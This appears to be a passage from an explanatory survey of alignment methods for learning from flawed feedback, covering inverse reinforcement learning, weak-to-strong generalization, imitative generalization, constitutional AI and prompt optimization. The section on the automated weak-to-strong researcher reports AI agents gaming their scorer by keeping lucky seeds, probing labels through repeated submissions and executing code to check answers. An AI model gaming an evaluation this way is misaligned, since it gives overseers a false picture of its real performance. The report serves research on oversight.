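A learner doesn't need a detailed description of demonstrators' mistakes if it is told how large they can be. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) limit how far each demonstrator can fall short of the best possible behavior, and keep only the reward functions consistent with every limit. Suppose one cyclist always takes route A, another with the same tastes always takes route B, and neither scores more than four points below the best of the three routes. The penalty for a hill must then be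 between one and six points.

Kim and colleagues prove that sufficiently varied demonstrations can identify the right rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. They also construct cases where noisy-choice and ranking methods retain a fixed error while the error of their method becomes as small as desired. However, their method needs someone to supply the limits. If a hill really subtracts six points, a limit of three instead of four narrows the range for that penalty to between two and five, which excludes the true value. Limits that are too loose exclude very little.

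Rankings add information that the demonstrations lack, but they require extra annotation. They also make the learner rely on an assumption about the judge instead of the demonstrator, namely that the judge usually ranks better attempts above worse ones. When the crowd ranked recordings of Enduro with only 59% accuracy, T-REX scored zero. Kim and colleagues add that rankings don't help when demonstrators are equally good but specialize in different tasks.

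Developers can generate rankings without a judge, but only by making another assumption. Brown and colleagues ranked demonstrations by date, assuming that a learner improves with practice, and found that T-REX often still worked on the simulated robots. Other methods add random noise to a policy learned from the demonstrations and assume that the noisier versions are worse. Ziebart and colleagues warn that this can fail if most demonstrations are already very poor.

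Minimizing subdominance doesn't require modeling demonstrators' mistakes, but developers have to list the relevant measures of performance and know that lower is better for each. If the list leaves out safety, a model can beat every demonstration on the listed measures by taking risks that no demonstrator would take.

A learner can also ask for other kinds of evidence. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks a person for more demonstrations that focus on aspects of the task she had neglected. It then uses a separate β for each aspect, high for those she was told to attend to and low for the rest. This takes more of her time and assumes she can do well at something once she pays attention to it.

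An independent measure of success is the most informative evidence. In *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) give a model a true score at the end of each attempt. When an attempt scores higher than the worst demonstration in the collection that the model imitates, they add it, so the collection keeps improving. But this requires a score that developers can trust, and developers infer goals from behavior mainly because they often don't have one.

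People infer one another's goals from imperfect behavior, and they often agree on what those goals are. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make. A language model might learn some of these assumptions from text, since people write a lot about one another's mistakes. It would also learn people's disagreements, because judgments about what is rational differ between cultures, and a person's judgments of their own values can depend on the order in which questions are asked.

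## Can a strong model trained on weak labels do better than the labels?

A learner that knows nothing about cycling has to infer both a rider's goals and her mistakes from the same few choices. On the elicitation view, a large language model already has much of the knowledge it needs. If it can already tell correct code from faulty code, an annotator's labels only have to show that she wants it to make that distinction, so many of them could be wrong without doing much harm.

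This is hard to test with people, since the interesting case is a model that knows more than its annotators. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a small language model as the annotator in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). For each task, they fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for half of the data. This weak supervisor then labeled the other half, and they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistaken ones. They also fine-tuned a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels and used its score as the ceiling for what the student could have achieved.

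They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has gained 15 of the 30 possible points, for a PGR of 0.5. A student that copied every mistake would score 60%, for a PGR of 0, while one that copied none could reach 90%, for a PGR of 1. Any PGR above 0 counts as weak-to-strong generalization.

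### OpenAI's results in 2023

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They turned 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. They also used chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, and reward modeling, where it had to predict which of two chatbot answers an annotator had preferred. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely.

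| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Typically about half, when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4 | Recovery improves |
| Chess puzzles | Above 40% for models of similar size, near zero with the smallest supervisors | Recovery worsens |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Roughly constant |

The low figure for reward modeling is the most worrying, because that task is the closest to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that, without better methods, training on human feedback would probably work poorly for models far more capable than people.

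They had some success with remedies for particular tasks. In chess, they trained a series of students of increasing size, each on labels from the one before. This worked better than training the largest student directly on the original weak labels, but it helped little on language tasks and not at all in reward modeling. For reward modeling, they first fine-tuned the student on the text of the conversations and answers, without the annotators' preferences, which raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points.

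A positive PGR does not prove that the student learned anything from the labels. The large models had seen many chess games during pretraining, and some did worse after training on a much weaker supervisor's labels than they did without that training.

### The confidence loss

Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student toward the supervisor's label even when the student has good reason to disagree. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that also pulls it toward its own current answer. On a yes-or-no question, let f be the student's probability of "yes", w the supervisor's, and f̂ the student's answer rounded to 1 or 0. With CE for cross-entropy, the loss is

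(1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

This is the same as training on a blended label, (1 − α) · w + α · f̂, where w is the supervisor's label and f̂ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the student puts 80% on "yes" and the supervisor puts 30%. Ordinary training pulls the student down toward 30%. With α at 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so the student stays close to 80%.

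Burns and colleagues raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The supervisor's labels therefore carry the most weight at the start, while the student is still learning the task. They also set the rounding threshold so that half of the answers in each batch counted as "yes", because they had balanced the datasets that way. This threshold gives the student some extra information about the right answers and is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

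The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcing a student's confidence helps only if its answers are better than the supervisor's, which is often not the case for small students.

The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary fine-tuning on 16 of them, though chance could explain a difference of that size. EleutherAI had expected the loss to have a small effect, since OpenAI's results showed little benefit for models this size. It also tried other loss functions, removing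 suspicious labels, and retraining the student on data the student had relabeled, but none of these reliably helped.

### Why the student doesn't copy every mistake

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited data, the student would become the perfect copy in the proof of the cap, with a PGR of zero. After ordinary fine-tuning, their students' agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means the students copied some mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, both must be wrong on at least 10%. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to memorize them.

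EleutherAI suggests thinking about this using Bayes' rule. The labels are better evidence for "answer as the supervisor would" than for "answer correctly", because only the first rule predicts the supervisor's mistakes. But pretraining has made the second rule far more natural for the student model, so it starts out much more probable.

For example, suppose the supervisor is wrong on one question in ten, and describing its pattern of mistakes would take the student 1,000 bits more than describing the task. Knowing which labels will be wrong saves an average of 0.47 bits per label. An ideal Bayesian student would therefore prefer the correct rule until it had seen about 2,100 labels, and the rule that copies the supervisor's mistakes after that. If the mistakes followed a simpler pattern that took only 50 extra bits to describe, the student would switch after about 107 labels. Fine-tuning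 is not exact Bayesian inference, but when Burns and colleagues simulated different kinds of errors, they also found that errors that were harder to imitate led to stronger weak-to-strong generalization.

Two of their other experiments support the idea that the student already knows most of what it needs. When they put a few weakly labeled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, the largest students did about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning, or better. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to pick out the correct answers. The probe was right 72% of the time on the student before fine-tuning, 78% after fine-tuning on weak labels, and 82% after fine-tuning on correct labels. It was also clearly more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers, which suggests that the student's activations contained information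 about the correct answers that its outputs didn't reflect.

A student can also learn things that its supervisor could not. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove this for small neural networks in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, using data they compare to pictures of dogs. A dog's face is easy to learn and its tail is hard. The supervisor is too simple to learn tails, so it guesses at random when a picture shows only a tail. When a picture shows both a face and a tail, it recognizes the face and gives the right label. The student can learn what tails look like from those pictures, and then correctly classify pictures that show only a tail. The proof requires enough pictures that show both.

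### Which errors get through

When the answer is a number, such as a score for an essay, there is a simple formula for how much the student gains. Suppose a supervisor's scores have a mean squared error of 25. Its habit of overrating long essays contributes 9, and an erratic reaction to layout contributes the other 16. The student's features include length but nothing that could reproduce the reaction to layout. When it fits the supervisor's scores as closely as it can, it picks up only the length bias:

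supervisor's error (25) = student's error (9) + squared disagreement between them (16)

The student's gain over its supervisor therefore equals the disagreement between them. Li and Cai (2026) credit this result to Charikar and colleagues (2024) in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. The result holds for squared error when the student's features can express the correct answer. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) extend the link between gain and disagreement to other measures of error in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. Their analysis suggests that larger students and more confident predictions make a gain more likely, which fits OpenAI's results. They also recommend reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of student and supervisor in the loss and is less sensitive to the supervisor's uncertainty. Their students consistently improved when they added it.

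The most accurate supervisor is not always the best one to learn from. In an example from Li and Cai, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. These numbers could arise if the student had an unavoidable error of 2 and the supervisors' error split into parts of 4 and 1. The student's error would then be 2 + 1 = 3 if it filtered out the larger part, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it filtered out the smaller part. A developer who hires several annotators, or combines annotators with AI judges, faces the same problem when deciding how much weight to give each.

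Unlabeled data is not enough to tell whether a strong model does better than the weak labels it was trained on. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs, identical labels from two supervisors and identical trained students, but different correct answers. Learning from the first supervisor lowers the error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other, and the developer cannot tell from anything she observes which situation she is in. A small number of correct labels is enough to tell, at least for the linear learners that Li and Cai study.

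### When more labels or more training hurt

If a student learns to copy its supervisor's errors once it has seen enough of them, it might do best when training stops early. In Burns and colleagues' reward modeling experiments, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to the PGR in reward modeling and 15 on language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. The confidence loss reduced the fall in accuracy on language tasks.

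Similarly, Oh and colleagues found that when their networks have plenty of data, the student's error falls almost to zero while it still disagrees with many of the supervisor's labels. If training continues until the student fits all the labels, its error returns to nearly the supervisor's level. When data is scarce, a student can sometimes fit every label and still do well on new examples, but with too little data the wrong labels damage its performance.

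The number of labels can matter even when training always runs to the end. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a supervisor and a student that are the same kind of linear model, trained in the same way. The student can still outperform the supervisor, because a limited number of labels lets it match the supervisor only in part. With too few labels it misses the real pattern, and with too many it learns the supervisor's noise. The width of the useful range depends on the data. If the student also has more features than the supervisor, whichever is scarcer, labels or features, limits how closely the student matches the supervisor. When features are scarcer, adding labels helps instead of hurting.

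Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite evidence from language models. Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found that when a student model trained on more than a certain number of labels from a weaker model, its advantage over the weaker model shrank toward zero, even when the student was much more capable.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that, under good conditions, the student's error can shrink as the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error falls tenfold, the student's falls a hundredfold. If training stops at a different point, or the patterns to learn are more complicated, the improvement is smaller or disappears. These results are about simple networks, and developers can't use them to work out how many labels to give a particular language model.

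### What the weak model knows

So far, the student's advantage has come from what it already knows. But a small supervisor fine-tuned on correct labels may also know things about the task that the student doesn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using 12 pairs of open models on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion.

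| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student after training on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Supervisor or correctly trained student is right | 89.2% |

The student started out less accurate than its supervisor and finished more accurate, recovering about 46% of the gap on these averages.

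Goel and colleagues then looked at questions where the supervisor was wrong but a student trained on correct labels was right. The weakly trained student answered 71.9% of these correctly, which it could not have done by copying the supervisor. On questions where the supervisor was right and the correctly trained student was wrong, the weakly trained student answered 42.2% correctly. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed on from the supervisor, although some of these answers could be lucky guesses because each question had only two possible answers. The last row of the table shows that OpenAI's ceiling is not a true upper limit, since a student that combined everything the supervisor and the correctly trained student knew would score almost three points higher.

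Goel and colleagues also measured how similar each supervisor was to its student before training, based on how often the two gave the same answers beyond what their accuracies would predict. The less similar they were, the more the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of that reflects differences in accuracy, since a student that starts far behind its supervisor differs more from it and has more to gain. After the researchers adjusted for this, the correlation was −0.35. They caution that this correlation does not prove the differences cause the gain.

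Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 language models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. When future models supervise a student model, they may therefore have less to teach it, and their mistakes may be ones it would make anyway.

### Choosing which labels to use

Because mistakes in the labels hurt the strong model's performance, Burns and colleagues tried to filter them out by keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the supervisor's labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were.

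The labels that survive filtering tend to belong to easy questions. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) finds that this leaves students weak on hard ones. Similarly, when Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained models only on easy chess puzzles, with correct answers, the models improved on average but not on the hardest puzzles. The 2025 paper proposes a two-stage method that improves the questions as well as the labels. In mathematics, the method recovered up to 100% of the gap for some models.

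In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) train a classifier to predict which questions the student can already answer, and use the student's own answers to those questions instead of weak labels. For the remaining questions, they smooth the weak supervisor's labels and use those. On three benchmarks, this method beat the alternatives they tried.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network that uses the supervisor's internal state as it finishes its answer to predict whether the label is correct. Training the network requires some questions with known answers, which can come from a different dataset in the same format. The network then scores the supervisor's labels on new questions, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring ones.

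In one test, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters supervised one with 14 billion. The smaller model solved only 6.9% of chess puzzles, but about 95% of the labels that the filter kept were correct.

| Training data for the larger model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Supervisor's labels, random puzzles | 38.1% |
| Correct labels | 39.9% |
| Supervisor's labels, filtered by trust | 44.1% |
| Correct labels on those same filtered puzzles | 43.6% |
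| Trust-filtered labels, passed through a chain of growing models | 48.2% |

Correcting the few wrong labels among the filtered puzzles did not help, so the choice of puzzles must account for most of the gain. The filter favored easier puzzles, but a random selection of the same difficulty gave only 35.9%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also checked the filtered moves that differed from the dataset's official answers, and a chess program often rated these moves higher.

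In the first row, training on the supervisor's labels took the student from zero to 38.1%. If the supervisor was no better on the training puzzles than on the test, more than nine in ten of those labels were wrong. The student probably learned mainly how to give its answer in the required form, which is elicitation in OpenAI's terms.

Results with other models were weaker. An OLMo model with 7 billion parameters solved 41.2% of puzzles after training on filtered labels and 52.9% after training on correct ones. The filter also worked less well when the task's format changed.

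The study's general-knowledge tests show that PGR can overstate how much a student gains from training on weak labels. The supervisor scored 52.6%, while the 14-billion-parameter student scored 79.4% before training and 87.0% after training on correct labels. By OpenAI's formula, the untrained student would already have a PGR of 0.78. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measured progress from the untrained student's score. On that scale, training on randomly chosen weak labels produced 87% of the improvement from correct labels, and training on filtered weak labels produced 101%.

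### Nine Claude agents on the same problem

By 2026, AI agents could search for better methods themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues assigned this search to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred, similar to the reward modeling task on which OpenAI had recovered little of the performance gap.

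Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, a total of 800 hours across all agents, at a cost of about $18,000. Each started from a different vague suggestion, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. They reached a PGR of 0.97.

The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to other tasks, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 in checking math answers and 0.47 in checking code, twice the human baseline. The runner-up reached 0.75 in math but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker there.

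The headline figure of 0.97 needs some caution because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on that test. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find out which label was correct. On code, agents ran the programs to see if they worked. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. The success in math and code is therefore better evidence than the headline figure.

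Even when the agents did not cheat, they relied on a score computed from correct answers to learn which ideas worked. A developer whose annotators cannot recognize correct answers would not have that score. EleutherAI likewise notes that in weak-to-strong training generally, a model may generalize as intended, but confirming this takes a more reliable source of truth than ordinary human labels.

### Correcting labels with a noise model

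One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and corrects it accordingly. Li and Cai trace models of label noise to Dawid and Skene in 1979. These models can work without any correct answers by measuring how often labelers agree.

Take annotators A, B and C from the start, who are right on 60%, 70% and 80% of two-option questions. If their errors are independent, A and B agree on 54% of questions, A and C on 56%, and B and C on 62%. Now define each annotator's edge as twice her accuracy minus one, which gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. For any pair,

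agreement = (1 + product of their edges) / 2

A developer who sees only the three agreement rates can calculate the products, which are 0.08, 0.12 and 0.24. The square of A's edge is 0.08 × 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.04, so her edge is 0.2 and her accuracy is 60%. The same calculation for B and C shows that C is the most accurate, so the developer can give her answers more weight. This assumes that the annotators do better than chance. If they share misconceptions, they agree more often and the calculation overestimates their accuracy.

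The agents had one supervisor instead of three annotators, so they used the strong model itself as another source of evidence. For each pair of responses, A and B, their method works as follows:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which response is better, using several differently worded prompts and both orders. The differences between its probabilities for A and B provide a starting estimate.
2. Record the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
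3. Use these features to estimate how often the supervisor chooses A when A is really better, and how often when B is. The method picks the error rates that best explain all the supervisor's labels, without seeing any correct answers.
4. Combine the starting estimate with the supervisor's label by Bayes' rule, and make the result sharper where it is confident and softer where it is uncertain.
5. Fine-tune the strong model on these corrected labels. Then use its new predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates and correct the labels again. Do this twice.

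After training, the student answers new questions by itself.

Suppose the strong model puts 80% on A, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time on pairs like this one, the probability of A falls to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 31%

If the label is right only 55% of the time, it barely changes the strong model's prediction, and the probability of A is still 77%. A more reliable label can overturn the prediction. Repeating the procedure is a form of expectation–maximization, a standard way to estimate unknown answers and error rates together.

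The method depends on the strong model's initial preferences being useful. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, to predict which responses people found more helpful. Their best version improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, because they made the model choose A or B without reasoning first.

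According to the technical report, the method Anthropic tried in production was the noise model, although Anthropic's announcement describes it as the agents' most effective method. The production test therefore provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

### From weak models to human annotators

In all these experiments, a small model stands in for the annotator. Burns and colleagues name two ways this could make the results too optimistic.

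A strong student may find human mistakes easier to imitate than a small model's. Pretraining makes a language model very good at predicting what people will say, including when they are wrong, but gives it no comparable training in predicting a small model's mistakes. In the Bayesian example, human mistakes might take only 50 extra bits to describe instead of 1,000, so the student would switch to copying much sooner. The finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes may not hold when the mistakes are human.

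Human mistakes can also follow patterns in the data. A supervisor might have learned to rely on a patient's age or on which machine took a scan, and the new examples might have the same misleading pattern. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that the student's advantage can then disappear, and proposes a remedy.

The other concern is that people had already written good answers to many of OpenAI's test questions, or to similar ones, and the large student models had probably read some of them in pretraining. Weak labels then only had to bring out answers the models had already seen. Nobody has written down the answers to questions beyond human ability, so a model that can answer them must have worked out the answers in some other way, and that knowledge may be harder to bring out.

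Burns and colleagues tested this second concern with image recognition, using student models that had learned from images without labels. The supervisor, an older network called AlexNet, labeled 56.6% of images correctly. The larger student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, a PGR of about 0.42. Weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge that a model never saw anyone express, though the student only had to recognize things that people recognize easily.

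Some of the later methods are also hard to use with human annotators. A trust function uses the supervisor's internal state, which a developer cannot read in a person. But a noise model needs only the annotator's labels and some sign of when she is likely to be wrong, such as her stated confidence or how long she took. As a more direct test, Burns and colleagues suggested having third graders supervise the strongest models.

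## What if the model learns or interprets the written instructions itself?

In weak-to-strong training, the student's pretraining shapes how it extends the labels to new cases, and nobody can read the rule it follows. A developer can instead search for written instructions that account for the labels and that people find plausible, then have people follow them on new cases.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) sets out a simplified version of this idea, which Paul Christiano proposed. The goal is a model that answers as a person would if she had learned from all the data the model has seen. Such a model could outperform its annotators because none of them has time to study that much data.

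### Two rules for recognizing a husky

Barnes imagines a collection of dog photographs, each labeled with its breed. The annotators are familiar with dogs but can't tell the breeds apart, and they have no guidebook. Every husky in the labeled photographs happens to be on snow, but some huskies in a new, unlabeled collection are on grass.

At least two rules fit the labels. One is that a husky is a big, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another is that a photograph shows a husky if its bottom half contains many white pixels. Nothing in the labels favors the first rule, so an ordinary network could easily learn the second and misclassify the huskies on grass. A person would immediately reject the second rule because she knows that a dog's breed doesn't depend on where it is standing.

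Imitative generalization puts that knowledge to use. Let z be a set of written instructions, and let P_H stand for the probabilities that people would give. The search looks for the z that maximizes

log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z), summing over every labeled photograph x and its label y

The first term is the prior, which measures how plausible people find the instructions before they see any labels. The second measures how strongly a person who trusts the instructions would expect the observed labels. This is Bayes' rule, with people's judgments in place of what is easy for a network to learn.

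Suppose there are 100 labeled photographs, and a person following either rule would give each label a probability of 95%. Suppose also that people consider the first rule a thousand times more plausible than the second.

| | Wolf-like dog | White pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility to a person | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Log of that plausibility | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Log-probability of the 100 labels | −5.1 | −5.1 |
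| Total | −9.7 | −16.6 |
| Probability of "husky" for a husky on grass | 95% | 5% |

The labels contribute the same amount to both totals, so the first rule's lead comes entirely from the prior.

Evidence can outweigh the prior. Suppose three photographs of other dogs on snow are mislabeled "husky". A person following the first rule would give each of those labels a probability of 5%, and a person following the second, the white-pixel rule, would give it 95%. Each mistake moves the comparison by log 19, or 2.9, toward the white-pixel rule, and three put it ahead. The method therefore remains vulnerable to systematic errors that a fairly plausible rule can describe. By the same arithmetic, a true rule that people find surprising can win once a few examples support it.

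People can't rate every set of instructions a computer might try, so Barnes would train one model to predict how plausible people would find a given set, z, and another to predict which label they would choose if they trusted z. Both models learn from people's comparisons, much as a reward model does. As the search reaches unfamiliar instructions, people judge some of those too, and the developer retrains both models to limit over-optimization.

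Once the search has found the best z, people use it to label a sample of the new photographs, and a final model learns to imitate their answers. The people reading z extend the rule from snow to grass, so the model sees huskies on grass during training. It only has to predict what people would say about more photographs of the same kind, which neural networks do well.

### The limits of a guidebook

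The final model imitates people, so its performance is capped at that of a person who has the best available guide. Suppose annotators can name 20% of the breeds unaided and 80% with the guide, while a network trained directly on the labels gets 95% right on photographs like those it learned from. Imitative generalization would then greatly outperform the unaided annotators, but it would still score 15 points lower than the ordinary network on familiar photographs. In exchange, it would protect against errors like the white-pixel rule.

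Barnes expects this kind of problem even with identifying dog breeds. Explaining how to recognize a breed is probably much harder than teaching someone with examples. People who look for features they can name may do worse than people or networks that recognize patterns without words. Diagrams would help with dogs because human vision is so good, but it is much less clear how any guide could enable a person to predict how a protein folds.

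Length is another obstacle. Instructions that captured everything a vision model knows would be so long that an annotator might need an impractical amount of time to find the passages she needed. Barnes suggests having AI systems help her by breaking the work into parts or debating what the text implies. Finding good instructions of that length is also harder than training a network, because there is no gradient, which ordinary training uses to determine which way to adjust each parameter. People could propose candidate rules, and a model could learn to imitate how they search.

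Barnes acknowledges that no one would label dogs this way in practice, since annotators could use a guide or study the labeled photographs and make their own notes. The method is for subjects where no guide exists and the patterns are too complicated for people to work out from examples. Those are also the subjects where a written explanation is most likely to be inadequate.

### A network with notes on its parts

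Because text is limited, z can be a neural network together with written notes on what its parts do. The notes might say that one neuron detects dog ears and that the final one indicates a husky. Someone who trusts the notes can run the network on a new photograph and read the answer from the final neuron.

Barnes illustrates the advantage with an annotator who is blind. To follow written instructions, she would have to work through the image pixel by pixel, calculating where the edges and other basic features are. With an annotated network, she could learn that the circuits for a fluffy coat, pointed ears and a tail were active, and conclude that the animal was probably a husky. She would be using the network's ability to see together with her own knowledge of what makes a dog a husky. A sighted person could use a network in the same way for patterns that no human can see.

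People can learn about the things a network detects by studying the network. OpenAI's Microscope is a collection of visualizations of the neurons in several vision networks, and Barnes reports that the team behind it learned a lot about identifying dog breeds by exploring it. She adds that it is hard to say whether such tools give people access to everything a network has learned.

The objective is the same as before, except that people now judge how plausible the network is when they read it with its notes. This works only if the notes are true. A circuit that detects snow but has the note "husky detector" would still predict the training labels well, so people can't find the mistake by checking the labels. The prior is supposed to catch it, because a person who sees that the "snow detector" activates the "husky detector" without any input from ears, tail or coat can reject the network as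 implausible.

That safeguard works if the note on the snow circuit is accurate. Suppose the note reads "thick white fur" instead. White fur is a sensible reason to call a dog a husky, so the connection looks plausible, and the total could be as high as it would be for a network that really did use fur. To find the error, she would have to look at what feeds the supposed fur circuit, where the notes might be about brightness and texture. She would find it much harder to judge what a plausible fur detector looks like at that level, and those notes could be wrong too.

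She could also test the circuit on pictures of empty snowfields. If it responds, she can tell that the note is false without any breed labels. But she has to think of testing snow, and with proteins, people may not know which confusing pattern to test for. Searching for notes that people find plausible also favors notes that merely sound right, just as having annotators judge a model's output favors polished but wrong answers. Barnes leaves open what kind of notes would let a person understand a network well enough to judge it.

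### Rules that people write and models apply

Developers have adopted a simpler arrangement, in which people write the instructions and a model interprets them. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early example, describes how the company trained a harmless assistant from a short list of principles called a "constitution".

Training had two stages. In the first, a model answered prompts, criticized its own answers and revised them, and Anthropic fine-tuned the original model on the revisions. In the second, the fine-tuned model wrote new answers, and a model judged which of two answers was better according to the principles. These judgments replaced annotators' comparisons in training a reward model. People did not label harmful outputs, but Anthropic still used human comparisons to make the model helpful.

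*Constitutional AI* reports that crowd workers preferred an assistant trained on a model's reading of a few written principles to assistants trained on thousands of human labels of harmfulness. The comparison doesn't isolate the reason, because the new assistant had also learned from its own revisions, and it doesn't show how well people would have done if they had applied the same principles.

This arrangement avoids the main limit of imitative generalization because nobody has to be able to follow the rules to the right answer. But what the rules mean in new cases then depends on the model's interpretation. Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested this approach with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal study, notes that the researchers found more specific principles better for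 steering particular behaviors. Given a general principle, the model interprets "good for humanity" using its training data, where some perspectives are more common than others. Developers may find it hard to detect the resulting bias before release.

More detailed rules leave less for the model to fill in. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series models the text of its safety specifications and trained them to reason about the relevant passages before answering. BlueDot's *Deliberative alignment* explains that in the reinforcement learning stage, a judge model scores each answer against the specification, and that score serves as the reward. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), who developed the method, report that it needed no human-written answers or reasoning. The models became harder to trick into giving harmful answers while refusing fewer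 harmless requests. These aims usually conflict, because a model can become safer just by refusing more requests.

These results measure how well a model follows a policy, not whether it would apply the policy to a difficult case better than the people who wrote it.

### A list of principles is not yet a decision

Written rules can also leave open how to resolve conflicts between them. Suppose a model is given three principles: prefer the more accurate answer, the shorter one and the friendlier one. Answer A is accurate but long and curt, while answer B is short and friendly but contains an error. Following the majority of the principles means choosing B, but putting accuracy first means choosing A. The list includes no rule for deciding which method is right.

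Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this matters by working backward from annotations to instructions. A language model read a sample of people's comparisons and proposed principles that would explain them. The researchers then used up to 30 of those principles to predict other comparisons. This method resembles the search for z, but without a human prior.

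A language model that read the whole list of principles predicted people's choices 64.5% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A simple vote among the principles scored 60.7%. The two methods agreed on only 73.4% of pairs, although they used the same principles. When Clifford and colleagues discarded weak principles and rewrote vague ones, agreement rose to 78.4%, and the two scores became almost equal, at 65.5% and 64.6%.

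Models also interpret individual principles differently. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favored 73.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% within a single model. A developer can therefore approve every principle on a list without knowing how a model will apply it.

The low scores also suggest that short lists miss much of what people prefer, although no set of rules could perfectly predict people who often disagree with each other.

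### Instructions written by an optimizer

A developer can have a computer improve instructions by trial and error instead of relying on people to write good ones. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing only the model's prompt, not its parameters.

GEPA starts with a short prompt, which a model uses to attempt a few training tasks. A language model then uses the attempts, their scores and any feedback, such as error messages from a program, to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new version does better on those tasks, it joins a pool of candidates. GEPA chooses the next prompt to revise from the candidates that score best on at least one task, because always revising the best overall prompt tends to stop producing improvements. Annotators could provide feedback by explaining their ratings in writing.

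One prompt, for a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice, began as a one-sentence instruction to write a search query. The optimized version included an instruction to use the second search to find whatever the first had missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

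Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters:

| Task | Starting prompt | Reinforcement learning | Optimized prompt |
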